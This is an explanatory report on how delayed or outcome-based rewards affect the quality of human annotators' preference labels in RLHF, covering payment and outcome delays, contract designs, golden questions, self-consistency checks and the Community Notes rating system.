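# How delayed downstream rewards affect the quality of human feedback in AI training

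## How human feedback trains AI, and what a delayed reward changes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers of chat assistants use it because much of what they want from an assistant, such as a clear explanation or a kind tone, cannot be checked against an answer key. Instead, people compare the model's answers. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model that scores answers, then train the assistant to produce answers that score well.

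A rater is any person or automated system that judges items in this way, and an annotator is a rater paid to label training data. The training signal is the set of judgements and scores used to train a model. Companies now control the quality of annotators' work mostly by having experts inspect some of it, as Liu, Wang and colleagues report in *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025). A company could instead wait and reward annotators for the downstream outcome, which is what eventually happens because of, or to, the answer they judged. For example, the advice might work, the user might come back, or the newly trained model might perform better. Forecasting tournaments already face a version of this choice, since they also find out months later whether a forecaster judged well.

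A reward based on downstream results is attractive because those results are closer to what the company wants than an annotator's first impression is. But the reward reaches the annotator late, and it also depends on many things other than the annotator's feedback.

### One judgement, from click to consequence

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant how to remove a damp patch on a bedroom wall. Answer A gives four tidy steps for scrubbing the wall and covering it with sealing paint. In Answer B, which is longer and duller, the assistant tells the tenant to find out where the water comes in before painting.

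An annotator reads both answers and clicks on the better one. This takes a few minutes at most. Liu and colleagues use a workload of 1,000 annotations a week as an illustration, which leaves under two and a half minutes for each in a 40-hour week. The annotator can see the text of the answers but not the wall.

The click enters the dataset as a 0 or 1 beside the question and the two answers. In Liu and colleagues' model, the annotator gives an item full attention with probability η (eta). The label then follows a real preference; otherwise it is in effect a coin toss. No one can tell from a single label which of the two happened.

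Large numbers of these labels then train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a score. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into ratings:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

where s(A) and s(B) are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the annotators' choices as well as possible. If annotators keep preferring tidy answers about paint, tidy answers about paint gain points. This step takes hours or days, and at the end of it the developer can see how often the reward model picks the same answer as the annotators on comparisons kept out of training. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on RLHF, calls that kind of accuracy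 "a proxy for a proxy", a proxy being a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome one cares about. The developer wants a good assistant, and a good predictor of clicks is only a step towards one.

Developers then train the assistant over days or weeks. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to produce answers that score higher. Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons, using direct preference optimisation. Test results are available at this stage, but only for the assistant as a whole.

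The effects on users appear last. The developer releases the assistant weeks or months after the annotator's click, and another tenant asks it about a damp wall and follows the advice. If the damp comes back the next winter, a year or more may have passed since the click. By then the developer may have replaced the assistant, and the tenant has probably told nobody who works on it. All these durations are rough orders of magnitude, since developers seldom publish their schedules.

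### Late payment, late knowledge and stand-ins

The phrase "delayed reward" runs together three things that call for different remedies.

Payment delay is the time between the judgement and the reward, even if everyone already knows the result. A developer who checks a label the day a rater gives it but pays the bonus three months later imposes only a payment delay. Cole, Kanz and Klapper isolated this delay in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* by having loan officers judge old loans with known repayment records and paying some of the officers three months late. The payer can remove this delay by paying sooner.

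Outcome delay is the time between a judgement and the point when anyone can know whether it was right. Faster payment doesn't shorten it, because nobody can know whether the judgement about the wall was right until winter comes. Unlike late payment, outcome delay also leaves the annotator judging for months without learning of any mistake, and the developer training models on labels that nobody has been able to check against results.

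Developers usually get around outcome delay by using a proxy. Instead of waiting until winter to see whether the wall stays dry, the developer asks the tenant at the end of the chat whether the answer helped. This shortens the wait to minutes, but the reward now depends on the tenant's impression of the answer. A tenant who has just received four tidy steps may well click "helpful" before finding out whether they work.

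Real schemes tend to combine proxies, outcome delays and payment delays. For example, a journal might reward its referees for the citations that accepted papers collect over two years, and pay them at the end of the following financial year. Citations would be a proxy for scientific value, the two years would be an outcome delay, and the further wait for payment would be a payment delay. If the referees did poor work, the journal could not tell from that alone which part of the scheme to fix.

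### What a reward can change

A reward can change how carefully raters work, which items they approve, what they say they believe, and who keeps rating. It can change some of these without changing others. For example, a rater whose bonus depends on users' clicks may read every answer as closely as before but pick more flattering answers over better ones.

Incentives can also shift what people report. Cole and colleagues found that loan officers who earned a bonus for every loan they approved also gave applicants better risk ratings, even though the ratings had no bearing on pay. This effect deserves particular attention in RLHF because raters' reports are the training signal.

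Liu and colleagues assume that an annotator accepts a contract only if its expected value, minus the effort, is at least as high as the value of turning the work down. Postponing part of the pay lowers the contract's value, especially for someone with rent due this month. A late bonus can therefore change the pool of raters before it changes anyone's behaviour. The people who can afford to wait are unlikely to have the same tastes as the assistant's users.

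Selection quality measures whether approvals have got better or worse. It is how good the approved items turn out to be, counting both the bad items a rater approved and the good ones the rater rejected.

| | Item is good | Item is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Rater approves it | Right approval | Wrong approval |
| Rater rejects it | Wrong rejection | Right rejection |

In another invented case, 80 of 100 answers would work. A rater who approves everything makes 20 wrong approvals and no wrong rejections. A nervous rater who approves only the 30 safest answers, all of them good, makes no wrong approvals but 50 wrong rejections. The nervous rater has a perfect record among approved answers, despite rejecting most of the good ones. Which rater did better depends on how much harm a bad answer does compared with the loss of a good one.

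Later outcomes usually fill in only the top row of the table, the approved items. A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a rejected answer never reaches a tenant. A scheme that pays raters based on how approved items turn out can therefore penalize wrong approvals but not wrong rejections, so a rater who wants to avoid penalties will approve less. An annotator comparing two answers has to pick one and so can't reject both, but the outcome of the losing answer is still unknown.

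### When care pays

Whether a rater takes care depends on what care earns and what it costs. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, work this out for online workers who can choose between high and low quality. If the basic pay is guaranteed, a bonus leads to careful work when the bonus, multiplied by the rise in the worker's perceived chance of earning it, exceeds the extra cost of doing the job well. Adding a wait, and some doubt about whether the money will ever come, gives the condition

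b × d × q × Δp > c

The bonus is b. The discount for waiting, d, is what a dollar promised for later is worth to the rater now, so d = 1 means that waiting doesn't reduce its value. The probability the rater assigns to the payer handing over a bonus once it is earned is q. Δp is the increase in the chance of earning the bonus when the rater takes care, and c is the cost of that care in money.

Some invented numbers show how the terms compare. Suppose the bonus for a batch of labels is $2, and careful labelling takes $0.50 worth of the annotator's time and raises the chance of the bonus by 0.4. If the company pays at once and the annotator has no doubts, care is worth $0.80, so the annotator labels carefully. With a wait and some doubt (d = q = 0.9), care is still worth about $0.65. But if the company ties the bonus to a remote proxy that careful labelling hardly affects, and Δp falls to 0.1,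 care is worth only about $0.16 and the annotator does better by skimming.

In this example, the weak link between care and reward stops careful work, but the wait alone does not. With q at 0.9 and Δp at 0.4, the wait would stop careful work only if d fell below 0.7. Making up for the weak link would take a bonus of more than $6.

How low d goes in practice is less certain than a figure of 0.9 suggests. *Self-Control at Work* (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan) describes a year-long experiment that randomly assigned paydays to full-time data entry workers, whose job is close to annotation. Their effort rose as payday approached. The working-paper version, *Self Control at Work*, reports that output rose 8% over the pay week. It calculates that, to explain this rise with a constant daily rate, workers would have to value the money 4% less for each day they waited. A summary by J-PAL, a research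 network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty policies, reports that workers entered 215 more fields on paydays than on other days, on a base of roughly 5,300.

At a loss of 4% a day, the annotator in the example would stop taking care once the wait reached ten days, and a dollar three months away would be worth about three cents. People do not seem to discount long waits that steeply, given that in Cole and colleagues' experiment, paying loan officers three months late cut the effort they put into screening loans by only 5 to 14%. Kaur and colleagues interpret their result as a problem of self-control, and the workers' other choices support them. Workers chose contracts that penalised low output and paid nothing extra for high output 36% of the time, which makes sense mainly for someone who wants to commit themselves to working harder later. If so, moving a payment from today to next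 week may reduce effort considerably, while moving it from next month to the month after may reduce it only a little.

Beliefs about payment also affect the work. Ho and colleagues asked 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to look for 20 spelling errors planted in an article. A $1 bonus for finding 75% of the errors that other workers found raised the average number found by 1.3. Telling workers without a bonus that finding one error would secure their basic pay of $0.50 lowered it by 1.5. Fear of rejection had evidently raised the average by about as much as the bonus did, so an annotator may take care even where the condition above fails. The experiment did not test q in the sense of trust that a company will keep a promise a year from now, and that trust would probably be harder to sustain.

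Δp is large only if care improves the work and the improvement shows in what the payer measures. Ho and colleagues found tasks where care made little difference. On recordings of heavily accented speech, workers who took longer were no more accurate. Bonuses made no significant difference at any of three thresholds, even though average accuracy without a bonus was 75.4%, which left plenty of room to improve.

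Comparing answers may often resemble that task. Suppose the company pays annotators for agreeing with an expert, and that a careful annotator and a careful expert each prefer answer A with probability 0.6. They agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while someone who tosses a coin agrees with the expert 50% of the time. If both prefer A with probability 0.9, they agree 82% of the time. On close calls, it therefore takes a large batch of checks to distinguish a careful annotator from someone tossing a coin, even if each check comes the same afternoon. A bonus that depends on the finished assistant further weakens the link between care and pay, because the assistant learns from many annotators' labels.

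The condition leaves out annotators' attitudes to risk. An annotator who dislikes risk values an uncertain $2 at less than its average payout, so the bonus would have to be larger than the formula implies. Liu and colleagues assume that annotators dislike risk, while *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses a similar model that also allows for annotators who seek risk or are indifferent to it.

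### Why much of the evidence comes from other fields

Direct measurements of these effects in AI training are scarce. Lambert describes collecting and processing preference data as "the most opaque part of the modern post-training pipeline". Outsiders usually don't see the detailed annotator instructions that developers and data vendors agree on, and their contracts often restrict the release of the data. Very few open models come with their human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a trained model reflects its annotators' instructions, let alone how the annotators' pay affected it.

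An experiment on delayed rewards also needs an outcome for each item that a rater judged. A bank has a repayment record for every loan, a paper has a citation count, and a forecasting question eventually resolves. An individual label used in a training run has no such outcome.

Results from those fields apply to annotators only if four conditions hold. Taking more care has to improve the judgement, which is plausible for reading a loan file and much less so for choosing between two short poems. Some later fact has to be able to show that the judgement was wrong. Annotators need reasons to expect to be paid and to care about their reputation that are comparable to those of the people studied, and a bank employee with ten years' service differs on both counts from a pieceworker who may never work for the same client again. The outcome also has to reflect what users want. Lambert lists as an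 open question whether labels that people produce at work transfer to the assistant's eventual users.

Automated raters aren't paid, so payment delay doesn't affect them, and neither do the impatience and doubt represented by d and q. Outcome delay and the use of proxies still do. A developer who wants an automated judge to learn from results must either wait for those results or train it on something that arrives earlier. A judge trained on citations will keep scoring papers by their likely citations, however little those have to do with scientific value.

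## Data annotators and the later performance of the model they train

Developers could pay annotators according to how well the finished model performs, instead of judging individual labels. If the model did well, everyone who had labelled its training data would get a bonus. Developers wouldn't have to decide, for example, whether a tidy answer about sealing paint was better than a dull one about finding the leak.

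Liu and colleagues argue in the revised version of their paper that this wouldn't work for preference annotation, because the model's performance is an "aggregate, delayed, and noisy proxy" for any one annotator's effort. It is aggregate because developers pool each annotator's labels with other people's, and often with AI-generated data, before training. It is delayed because developers can't test the model until training ends. It is noisy partly because developers evaluate a model on dozens of metrics, which may not improve together.

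How carefully annotators label data affects how well the model performs. Liu and colleagues cite Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), who found that models for summarisation and dialogue did worse as the share of wrong labels rose. They also cite reports of error rates above 20% in many preference datasets. But developers have trouble working out whose labels made the difference.

### One annotator's share of the result

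Suppose 500 annotators each supply 0.2% of the comparisons, and the model would score 10 points higher on a test if all of them took perfect care than if none did. One annotator's care then raises the score by about 0.02 points. Training a model twice on the same data rarely gives the same score, because the order of the data and other parts of training are random. If scores typically vary by 0.5 points from run to run, this noise is 25 times as large as the annotator's contribution.

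In principle, a developer could average out the noise by training many copies of the model, half on the annotator's careful labels and half on careless ones. Assessing just one of the 500 annotators this way would take about 5,000 runs of each kind. With that many runs, the difference of 0.02 points would be twice its standard error, a common rough test for telling an effect from chance.

Even 0.02 points is probably an overestimate. Liu and colleagues assume that better annotation brings diminishing returns, so one more careful annotator adds less when the other 499 are already careful. And because the bonus for all 500 depends on the same result, an annotator who skims still receives it when the others do well.

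Waiting for better evidence doesn't help much, because after a year of use the developer may know precisely how good the assistant is without knowing which annotators' labels made it good.

### Paying a supplier for an accurate model

Some theoretical work ties pay to the final model's performance. *Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that buys a program for deciding which patients to admit. The supplier labels the data and trains the program, and can secretly save money by labelling only part of the data. The hospital tests the program on its own cases and pays according to the program's accuracy.

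If the supplier can either do the job properly or cut corners, the smallest bonus that secures proper work is

B = (extra cost of proper work) / TV

TV is the total variation distance, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the test scores from proper work differ from those from cutting corners. At 1 the two sets of scores never overlap, so the buyer can tell from the score whether the supplier cut corners. At 0 they are identical, and no bonus is large enough to motivate proper work. The buyer pays the bonus whenever the score is more likely to have come from proper work than from cutting corners.

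This formula can be used to estimate the cost of the attribution problem. Suppose the annotator's 0.2% comes to 1,000 comparisons, and labelling them carefully takes $50 worth of extra time. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a shift of 0.02 points gives a TV of about 0.016, so the bonus has to be about $3,100. The company would have to promise that bonus to all 500 annotators, and because they share one score, either all of them would receive it or none would. Careful annotators would receive it about half the time, so the company would spend nearly $800,000 on average to get $25,000 worth of extra work. It could cut basic wages to make up for this, but then the annotators' income would depend largely on chance.

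A single supplier who provided all the data could shift the score by the full 10 points. TV would then be almost 1, and a bonus of little more than $25,000 would be enough. Delay has little effect by comparison. If waiting and doubt each reduced the bonus's value by a tenth, the bonus an annotator needs would rise from $3,100 to about $3,900, whereas being one of 500 annotators makes it more than 60 times the $50 cost of care.

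Ananthakrishnan, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning*, study a simpler payment, a fixed amount for each point of accuracy. They assume that a supplier who collects n examples can expect an accuracy of

1 − θ − k/n^p

where θ is the error that would remain however much data the supplier collected, and k and p describe how quickly extra examples help. The supplier keeps collecting until another example costs more than it adds to expected pay. With the right rate of pay, the buyer gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the benefit it would get if it could see the supplier's effort and knew the best achievable accuracy. The guarantee holds if the buyer does know that best accuracy, or if examples are cheap to collect.

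The buyer needs only one test case, and pays the supplier the full amount if the program gets it right and nothing if it gets it wrong. This works if the supplier cares only about average pay, as Ananthakrishnan and colleagues assume. That assumption might roughly hold for a firm with hundreds of such contracts, but probably not for a single annotator.

Both schemes depend on conditions that preference annotation lacks. One supplier provides all the data and trains the model, so nobody else shares the credit or blame. Effort means the number of examples, and the schemes assume the supplier labels them correctly. The buyer also has a test set with known answers, which it keeps from the supplier. It can therefore measure accuracy on the day the model arrives, with almost no outcome delay. A developer could get closer to these conditions by buying a whole category of data from one vendor, such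 as all its medical comparisons, and testing the model on medical questions. The vendor would still have to motivate its own annotators.

Another risk of setting targets in advance is that they may be too high. Saig and colleagues simulated their contracts using recorded learning curves, which show how a model's accuracy grows with more training data. The buyer had to predict the rest of the curve from a small pilot dataset. Predicting too low reduced the final accuracy only gradually, but predicting even slightly too high put the bonus out of reach, so the supplier profited most by using the smallest dataset possible. A developer who promises annotators a bonus based on next year's model could easily make this mistake, because the developer has to set the target before anyone knows what that model can achieve.

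A supplier could learn what the buyer wants through repeated dealings, but slowly. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues analyse a supplier who is initially unsure of the task and learns from feedback after each round. With linear pay, the buyer's accumulated loss over T rounds grows in proportion to T^(3/4). The average loss per round therefore falls as T^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If each round were a full training cycle of several months, halving the average loss would take years.

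### Checking the labels instead

Liu and colleagues propose paying annotators according to an inspection of n of their labels, whose result the company can observe within days. In their model, the annotator chooses η, the probability of giving an item full attention rather than flipping a coin, before the inspection.

An expert can do the inspecting by labelling the same items. The probability that annotator and expert agree is

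(1 + cη) / 2

where c is the average of 4(p − ½)(p_e − ½). Here p is the probability that an attentive annotator prefers answer A, and p_e is the probability that the expert does. On close calls c is near zero, and agreement barely depends on η.

The company can also show an annotator the same comparison twice, some time apart, and check whether the two labels match. Liu and colleagues call this self-consistency monitoring. They allow for attentive annotators who change their minds, which happens with probability δ/2. The two labels then match with probability

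(1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2

This does not require the annotator to share anyone else's taste. The table compares the two checks for an annotator who attends to every item and one who attends to 80% of them. The last column shows roughly how many checks are needed for the difference in agreement to reach two standard errors.

| Check | Agreement at η = 1 | Agreement at η = 0.8 | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
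| Expert, close calls (p and p_e both 0.6) | 52% | 51.6% | 62,000 |
| Expert, clear cases (p and p_e both 0.9) | 82% | 75.6% | 180 |
| Same question twice (δ = 0.02) | 99% | 89.2% | 40 |

Real datasets lie between these extremes. Liu and colleagues took four collections of AI answers with preference judgements (PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and Skywork) and calculated how many labels an expert would have to inspect to keep the risk of misjudging an annotator reasonably low. The first three required 100 to 500 labels per annotator. Skywork required far fewer because most of its comparisons have a clear winner. These are best-case figures, since the calculation assumes the expert knows exactly how likely people are to prefer each answer. If an annotator produced 1,000 labels a week, an expert would have to inspect a few hundred of them, and a company that could afford that might as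 well have the experts do the labelling.

Asking twice did better than this best case over a wide range of sample sizes, especially on PKU-SafeRLHF, where many comparisons are close. Adding 100 repeated questions to 1,000 labels raises the labeling cost by 10%, but it avoids paying an expert.

The result depends heavily on how annotators are careless. In Liu and colleagues' model, an inattentive annotator picks at random. A real one may follow a quick rule such as "choose the longer answer". Someone who always does that will match their own earlier label every time and pass with a perfect score. A tidy-minded annotator who prefers the advice about sealing paint both times will also pass. Annotators may also remember what they chose, which would raise the match rate without any extra care. Liu and colleagues assumed a δ of 0.02 rather than measuring it, and it could be far higher on comparisons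 that an annotator finds hard to decide. So this check is good at catching annotators who pick at random, but a company would need something else to catch those who consistently judge badly.

### Threshold bonuses and linear pay

Once the company has its n checks, it has to turn them into money. Under a threshold contract, it pays a basic wage and adds a fixed bonus if enough labels pass. Under a linear contract, pay rises steadily with the share that pass. Liu and colleagues compare both with an ideal in which the company can see η directly and simply pays for the quality it wants. Apart from constant factors, the company's shortfall from this ideal shrinks as follows:

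- Threshold contract: 1 / √(I × n × log n)
- Linear contract: 1 / (I × n)

I is the Fisher information, which measures how much information one inspected label gives the company about η. For both kinds of check it equals c²/(1 − c²η²), with c replaced by 1 − δ when the company asks twice. Raising the number of inspected labels from 100 to 400 cuts the shortfall to a quarter of its size under linear pay, but only to about 44% under a threshold. Liu and colleagues prove that no other contract can make the shortfall shrink at a faster rate than linear pay does.

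The shortfall comes from risk, because the company has to compensate annotators who dislike uncertain pay. Linear pay depends on the average of n results, whose variance falls in proportion to 1/n.

With a threshold, some risk remains even when the test has hundreds of checks. A careful annotator is almost certain to pass such a test, and so can save effort by taking a little less care. The annotator does best by easing off until the expected pass rate is only slightly above the pass mark, by a margin that shrinks roughly as √(log n / n), where n is the number of checks. Bad luck can still cost the annotator the bonus at that point. As the company adds checks, the annotator can aim closer to the pass mark, which cancels much of the benefit of the extra checks.

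If annotators could choose only among a few fixed levels of care, they couldn't ease off slightly, and the shortfall under a threshold would shrink exponentially with n, as Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023) showed. Liu and colleagues let the level of care, η, take any value between 0 and 1, which seems closer to how people read, because an annotator can always skim one more answer.

They also simulated both contracts on the four datasets. Asking twice generally left a smaller shortfall than expert checks, especially on PKU-SafeRLHF. Linear pay approached the ideal faster than threshold pay, even when they raised δ as high as 0.20. The simulations assumed annotators' attitudes to money and effort, and no annotator was paid. Only HelpSteer's preference probabilities came from human ratings. UltraFeedback's came from GPT-4's scores, and the other two datasets' came from reward models. The simulations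 therefore show that the formulas work on realistic mixtures of easy and hard comparisons, but not that real annotators would respond as the model predicts.

A company may still have good reasons to prefer a threshold. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, which shares several authors with Liu and colleagues' paper, notes that a threshold gives the company firmer control over the quality an annotator chooses. If annotators didn't mind risk, extra checks would lose their advantage, because linear pay based on a single inspected label could reach the ideal, provided the company could set the basic wage as low as it liked. The same assumption lets Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use only one test case.

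### Golden questions

Golden questions are items whose answers the company already knows, mixed in with the ordinary work. They involve no outcome delay because the answers exist before the annotator starts.

The golden-questions paper derives two criteria for choosing golden questions. Their answers should be certain, because a wrong answer isn't evidence of carelessness when either answer is reasonable. They should also look like the rest of the work, or annotators will spot them and answer only those carefully. The paper recommends using between a few tens and a hundred, since annotators can learn to recognise a small set.

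To find suitable items, a company can run an existing reward model over its unlabelled comparisons, keep those where the model is most confident about which answer people prefer, and have human experts remove doubtful ones. The paper compared one model's predictions with the recorded preferences in six preference datasets. In most of them, the predictions matched the preferences more than 90% of the time on the 10% of items where the model was most confident.

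That last step matters because the reward model can be confidently wrong. If it is wrong about damp walls, the answer about sealing paint becomes the "known" answer, and an annotator who understands damp loses the bonus for choosing the better one. The company would then be paying annotators to repeat the old model's mistakes. Choosing only clear items also fails to test effort on hard comparisons, since an annotator can get the easy ones right at a glance and still guess on the hard ones.

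The paper includes a small experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. Each annotator picked the safer of two AI answers in nine comparisons, with a bonus of half the basic payment for getting both golden questions right. For 45 annotators, the golden questions looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added line telling them which answer to select.

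Among annotators with disguised golden questions, those who got both right scored 92.2% on the seven ordinary questions, and those who missed at least one scored 81.1%. With openly marked golden questions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The gap between better and worse annotators was therefore 11 points with disguised questions and 7 with marked ones, but with so few people and only seven ordinary questions each, this difference could easily be due to chance. Annotators could earn the same bonus with either type of golden question, so the experiment tests how well the questions detect careless work but does not show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

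### Withheld pay and bonuses in practice

The golden-questions paper reports that companies rely on an honour code where experts don't check the labels. It quotes a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Outlier, a platform for AI training work. The user complained about people who "tried to cheat and scam the system" and then objected when they lost their accounts and pay. One anonymous post cannot show how often platforms withhold pay, or how often they do so fairly.

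Fairness would matter to honest annotators as well as cheats. Ho and colleagues' proofreaders found more errors when they feared losing their basic pay, but they could keep it by doing better work. An annotator who thinks a platform will refuse payment whatever the quality of the work has no such reason to take care. Late reviews also let mistakes accumulate. If an annotator misreads an instruction, produces 1,000 labels a week and hears about the mistake after four weeks, the company has 4,000 labels with the same error. Paying the annotator sooner would not have corrected these labels.

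*Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks* (Abel, Dawi and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that shows how a bonus can affect workers who doubt the scorer. The researchers recruited 1,491 Americans on Prolific who volunteered to write fundraising messages for a charity working on food shortages. Some could earn one cent for each point their message scored, up to $1, with another $10 for the best 20 messages. Separately, the researchers randomly told participants that either people or an AI system would score the messages.

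Performance pay raised writing time by about 42 seconds (14%) when people scored the messages and by about 26 seconds (9%) when the AI system did. Participants rated the AI system as less able to recognise a good message, and this doubt accounted for more of the lost effort than concerns about fairness or transparency. In terms of the earlier condition, they may have seen a smaller Δp, because care seems less worthwhile if the judge won't notice it. Telling unpaid participants that the AI system would look for sympathetic and relatable messages, as a person might, did not restore their effort.

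The loss was concentrated among people who cared less about the cause, as measured by their support for government action on food shortages. Those below the median wrote for 12 to 14% less time under AI scoring, with or without performance pay, while Abel and colleagues found no detectable effect among the others. Many annotators presumably feel little attachment to the assistant they are helping to train, so they might respond more like the first group if a company checks their work with an automated judge. That is a guess from a different task, since writing an appeal for a food bank leaves more room for extra effort than choosing between two finished answers.

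An additional 162 seconds of writing was also associated with only a small rise in quality, of 0.08 standard deviations. If that relationship were causal, the 42 seconds added by performance pay would have raised quality by about 0.02 standard deviations, too little for most readers to notice. All participants waited about a week to learn how their messages had done, so the trial could not measure how the wait affected their effort.

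## Raters scored on matching the final verdict: Community Notes and a grant review trial

Expert checks and golden questions depend on someone knowing the right answer. When nobody does, an organisation can use consensus scoring, which rewards raters for agreeing with the group's final verdict.

Since September 2022, Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X (formerly Twitter), has scored raters on whether their ratings match the final verdict on a note. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, and X shows the note to everyone if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) studied 437,396 notes with about 35 million ratings. X had displayed only 10% of the notes.

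### Separating helpfulness from viewpoint

If X simply averaged the ratings, the larger political camp would decide which notes appeared. X instead fits a formula to all the ratings at once, which Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, write as

r = μ + h + i + f·g

The rating r is 1 for Helpful, 0.5 for Somewhat Helpful and 0 for Not Helpful. The term μ is the general level of ratings across the programme, h is how generous this rater tends to be, and i is the note's own helpfulness. The terms f and g place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so f·g is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. X estimates f from who tends to agree with whom, since contributors don't tell it their politics.

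Suppose 90% of raters belong to a camp with f = 1 and the rest to a camp with f = −1, with μ = 0.3 and h = 0 for everyone. Two invented notes get these ratings:

| | Average from large camp | Average from small camp | Overall average | i | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Note B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Note B has the higher average, but the formula attributes much of its support to shared viewpoint. X displays notes with an i of at least 0.4, so it shows Note A and not Note B. A note with an i below −0.05 gets the status Not Helpful, and anything in between stays at Needs More Ratings. These thresholds are from the basic version, which X has since refined. Chuai and colleagues explain that the fitting procedure also penalises large values of i five times as heavily as large values of f and g, so ratings raise a note's i only where viewpoint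 can't account for them.

### Rating Impact

X doesn't pay Community Notes contributors, but it controls who can write notes. In September 2022 it introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when a contributor's rating matches the note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't. New contributors must reach a minimum score before they can write notes. Writers have a separate score, and they lose the right to submit notes if at least three of their last five end up with Not Helpful status.

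Only ratings made before a note has a status count towards Rating Impact. This deliberate delay between rating and outcome prevents contributors from waiting for the verdict and copying it, but they can still guess what it will be.

Suppose a rating earns one point if it matches the final verdict and loses one if it doesn't. A contributor finds a note about an election helpful, but expects that if the note gets a verdict, there is a 70% chance it will be Not Helpful. Rating the note honestly would then change the contributor's score by −0.4 points on average, and rating it dishonestly by +0.4. The contributor could instead skip it and rate a note about a faked shark photo, where a 90% chance of matching the verdict would add 0.8 points on average. Consensus scoring could therefore change both how contributors rate disputed notes and which notes they choose to rate.

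It could also make them fairer. A note needs support from both camps to appear, so someone in the larger camp who rates Note B as Helpful out of loyalty gains nothing if X never displays it, and loses points if it ends up rated Not Helpful. The safest habit may be to ask whether the other side would also find the note helpful.

### What changed after the score arrived

Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings from before and after 1 October 2022, a date they chose to give the new rules time to take effect. X publishes the ratings but not its estimates of viewpoint and helpfulness, so they recreated the estimates for each week by running X's published code on all the ratings up to that week.

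The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Those who remained there were also closer to the centre, and their average distance from it fell from 0.522 to 0.413. Among 1,202 contributors who were active both before and after the cutoff, the correlation between viewpoint match (f·g) and rating fell from 0.792 to 0.525, so whether a contributor and a note were on the same side had become a much weaker predictor of the rating.

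Contributors also turned towards easier subjects. Over the 12 weeks on either side of the cutoff, the share of newly noted posts that were on controversial topics fell by 3.4 percentage points. The proportion of posts whose first note reached Helpful status rose from 6.1% to 12.6% on controversial topics and from 6.2% to 19.9% on other topics. Both rose partly because X relaxed its standard for Helpful at about the same time, so the relevant finding is that the proportion rose less on controversial topics.

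X's formula also became worse at predicting ratings. Its average squared error on the following week's ratings rose by 76%, from 0.093 to 0.163.

### How guessing the verdict distorts it

Alimohammadi and colleagues explain these changes with a model in which a contributor wants to report their honest opinion, r*, but also to match the verdict they expect, m. Missing either is costly, and the cost grows with the square of the distance. The best rating is then a weighted average:

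a = ρ·r* + (1 − ρ)·m

The weight ρ on a contributor's honest rating is 1 if they ignore the verdict. The model assumes that ρ is lower on controversial notes, where disagreeing seems riskier. For example, a contributor whose honest rating is 0.9 and who expects a verdict of 0.2 would aim for 0.76 on an uncontroversial note with ρ = 0.8. On a controversial note with ρ = 0.4, they would aim for 0.48 and probably click Somewhat Helpful.

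Adding more raters doesn't fix this, because an expectation that everyone shares remains in the average even when thousands of people's independent mistakes cancel out. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that if contributors put any weight on the expected verdict, the estimated helpfulness of at least one note will settle on the wrong value, no matter how many ratings come in. The formula also places people with mild minority views in the majority, so the minority looks smaller than it is.

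The proof shows what would happen if contributors conformed, but whether they did so because of Rating Impact is a separate question.

### Was Rating Impact the cause?

Twitter expanded the programme that September, ahead of the US midterm elections, and made notes visible to all US users in October. Elon Musk completed his purchase of the company on 27 October, less than four weeks after the cutoff. Any of these events could have changed who rated notes, what they rated and how they felt about the other side. The new rules applied to every contributor at once, so there is no comparison group without Rating Impact.

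The reported intervals are also wide. The interval for the minority's average distance from the centre runs from 0.345 to 0.699 before the cutoff and from 0.198 to 0.628 after it.

Alimohammadi and colleagues try to rule out the effect of newcomers by comparing contributors who were active before October with those who joined in the next three months. Between October and January, the established contributors moved towards the majority by about 0.05 on the viewpoint scale, while the newcomers hardly moved. But the newcomers also had Rating Impact scores, and those who wanted to write notes had more reason than most to care about them. X's code also places each contributor relative to all the others, so an influx of new people can shift the established contributors' positions without any of them changing their minds. The size of the shift also depends on the version of X's code. The minority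 share among established contributors fell by 6.6 percentage points over this period with the 2022 version, and by 3.0 with the 2025 version.

Alimohammadi and colleagues sort notes by topic only roughly. They class the football rivalry between Messi and Ronaldo as controversial and climate as uncontroversial. Their main classifier, which relies on keywords, gave the same topic as a language model for only about 11% of the notes that both could label. Still, the gap between controversial and other notes widened whichever classifier they used, and also when they ignored topics and defined controversial notes as those that divided raters most.

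The most persuasive comparison is of two groups of contributors over the same weeks. After the cutoff, the share of minority contributors' ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to everyone else's (interval 0.8 to 14.3), though they didn't rate fewer notes overall. An event that affected all contributors equally couldn't produce this difference, but a change of owner that pleased one camp and dismayed the other could.

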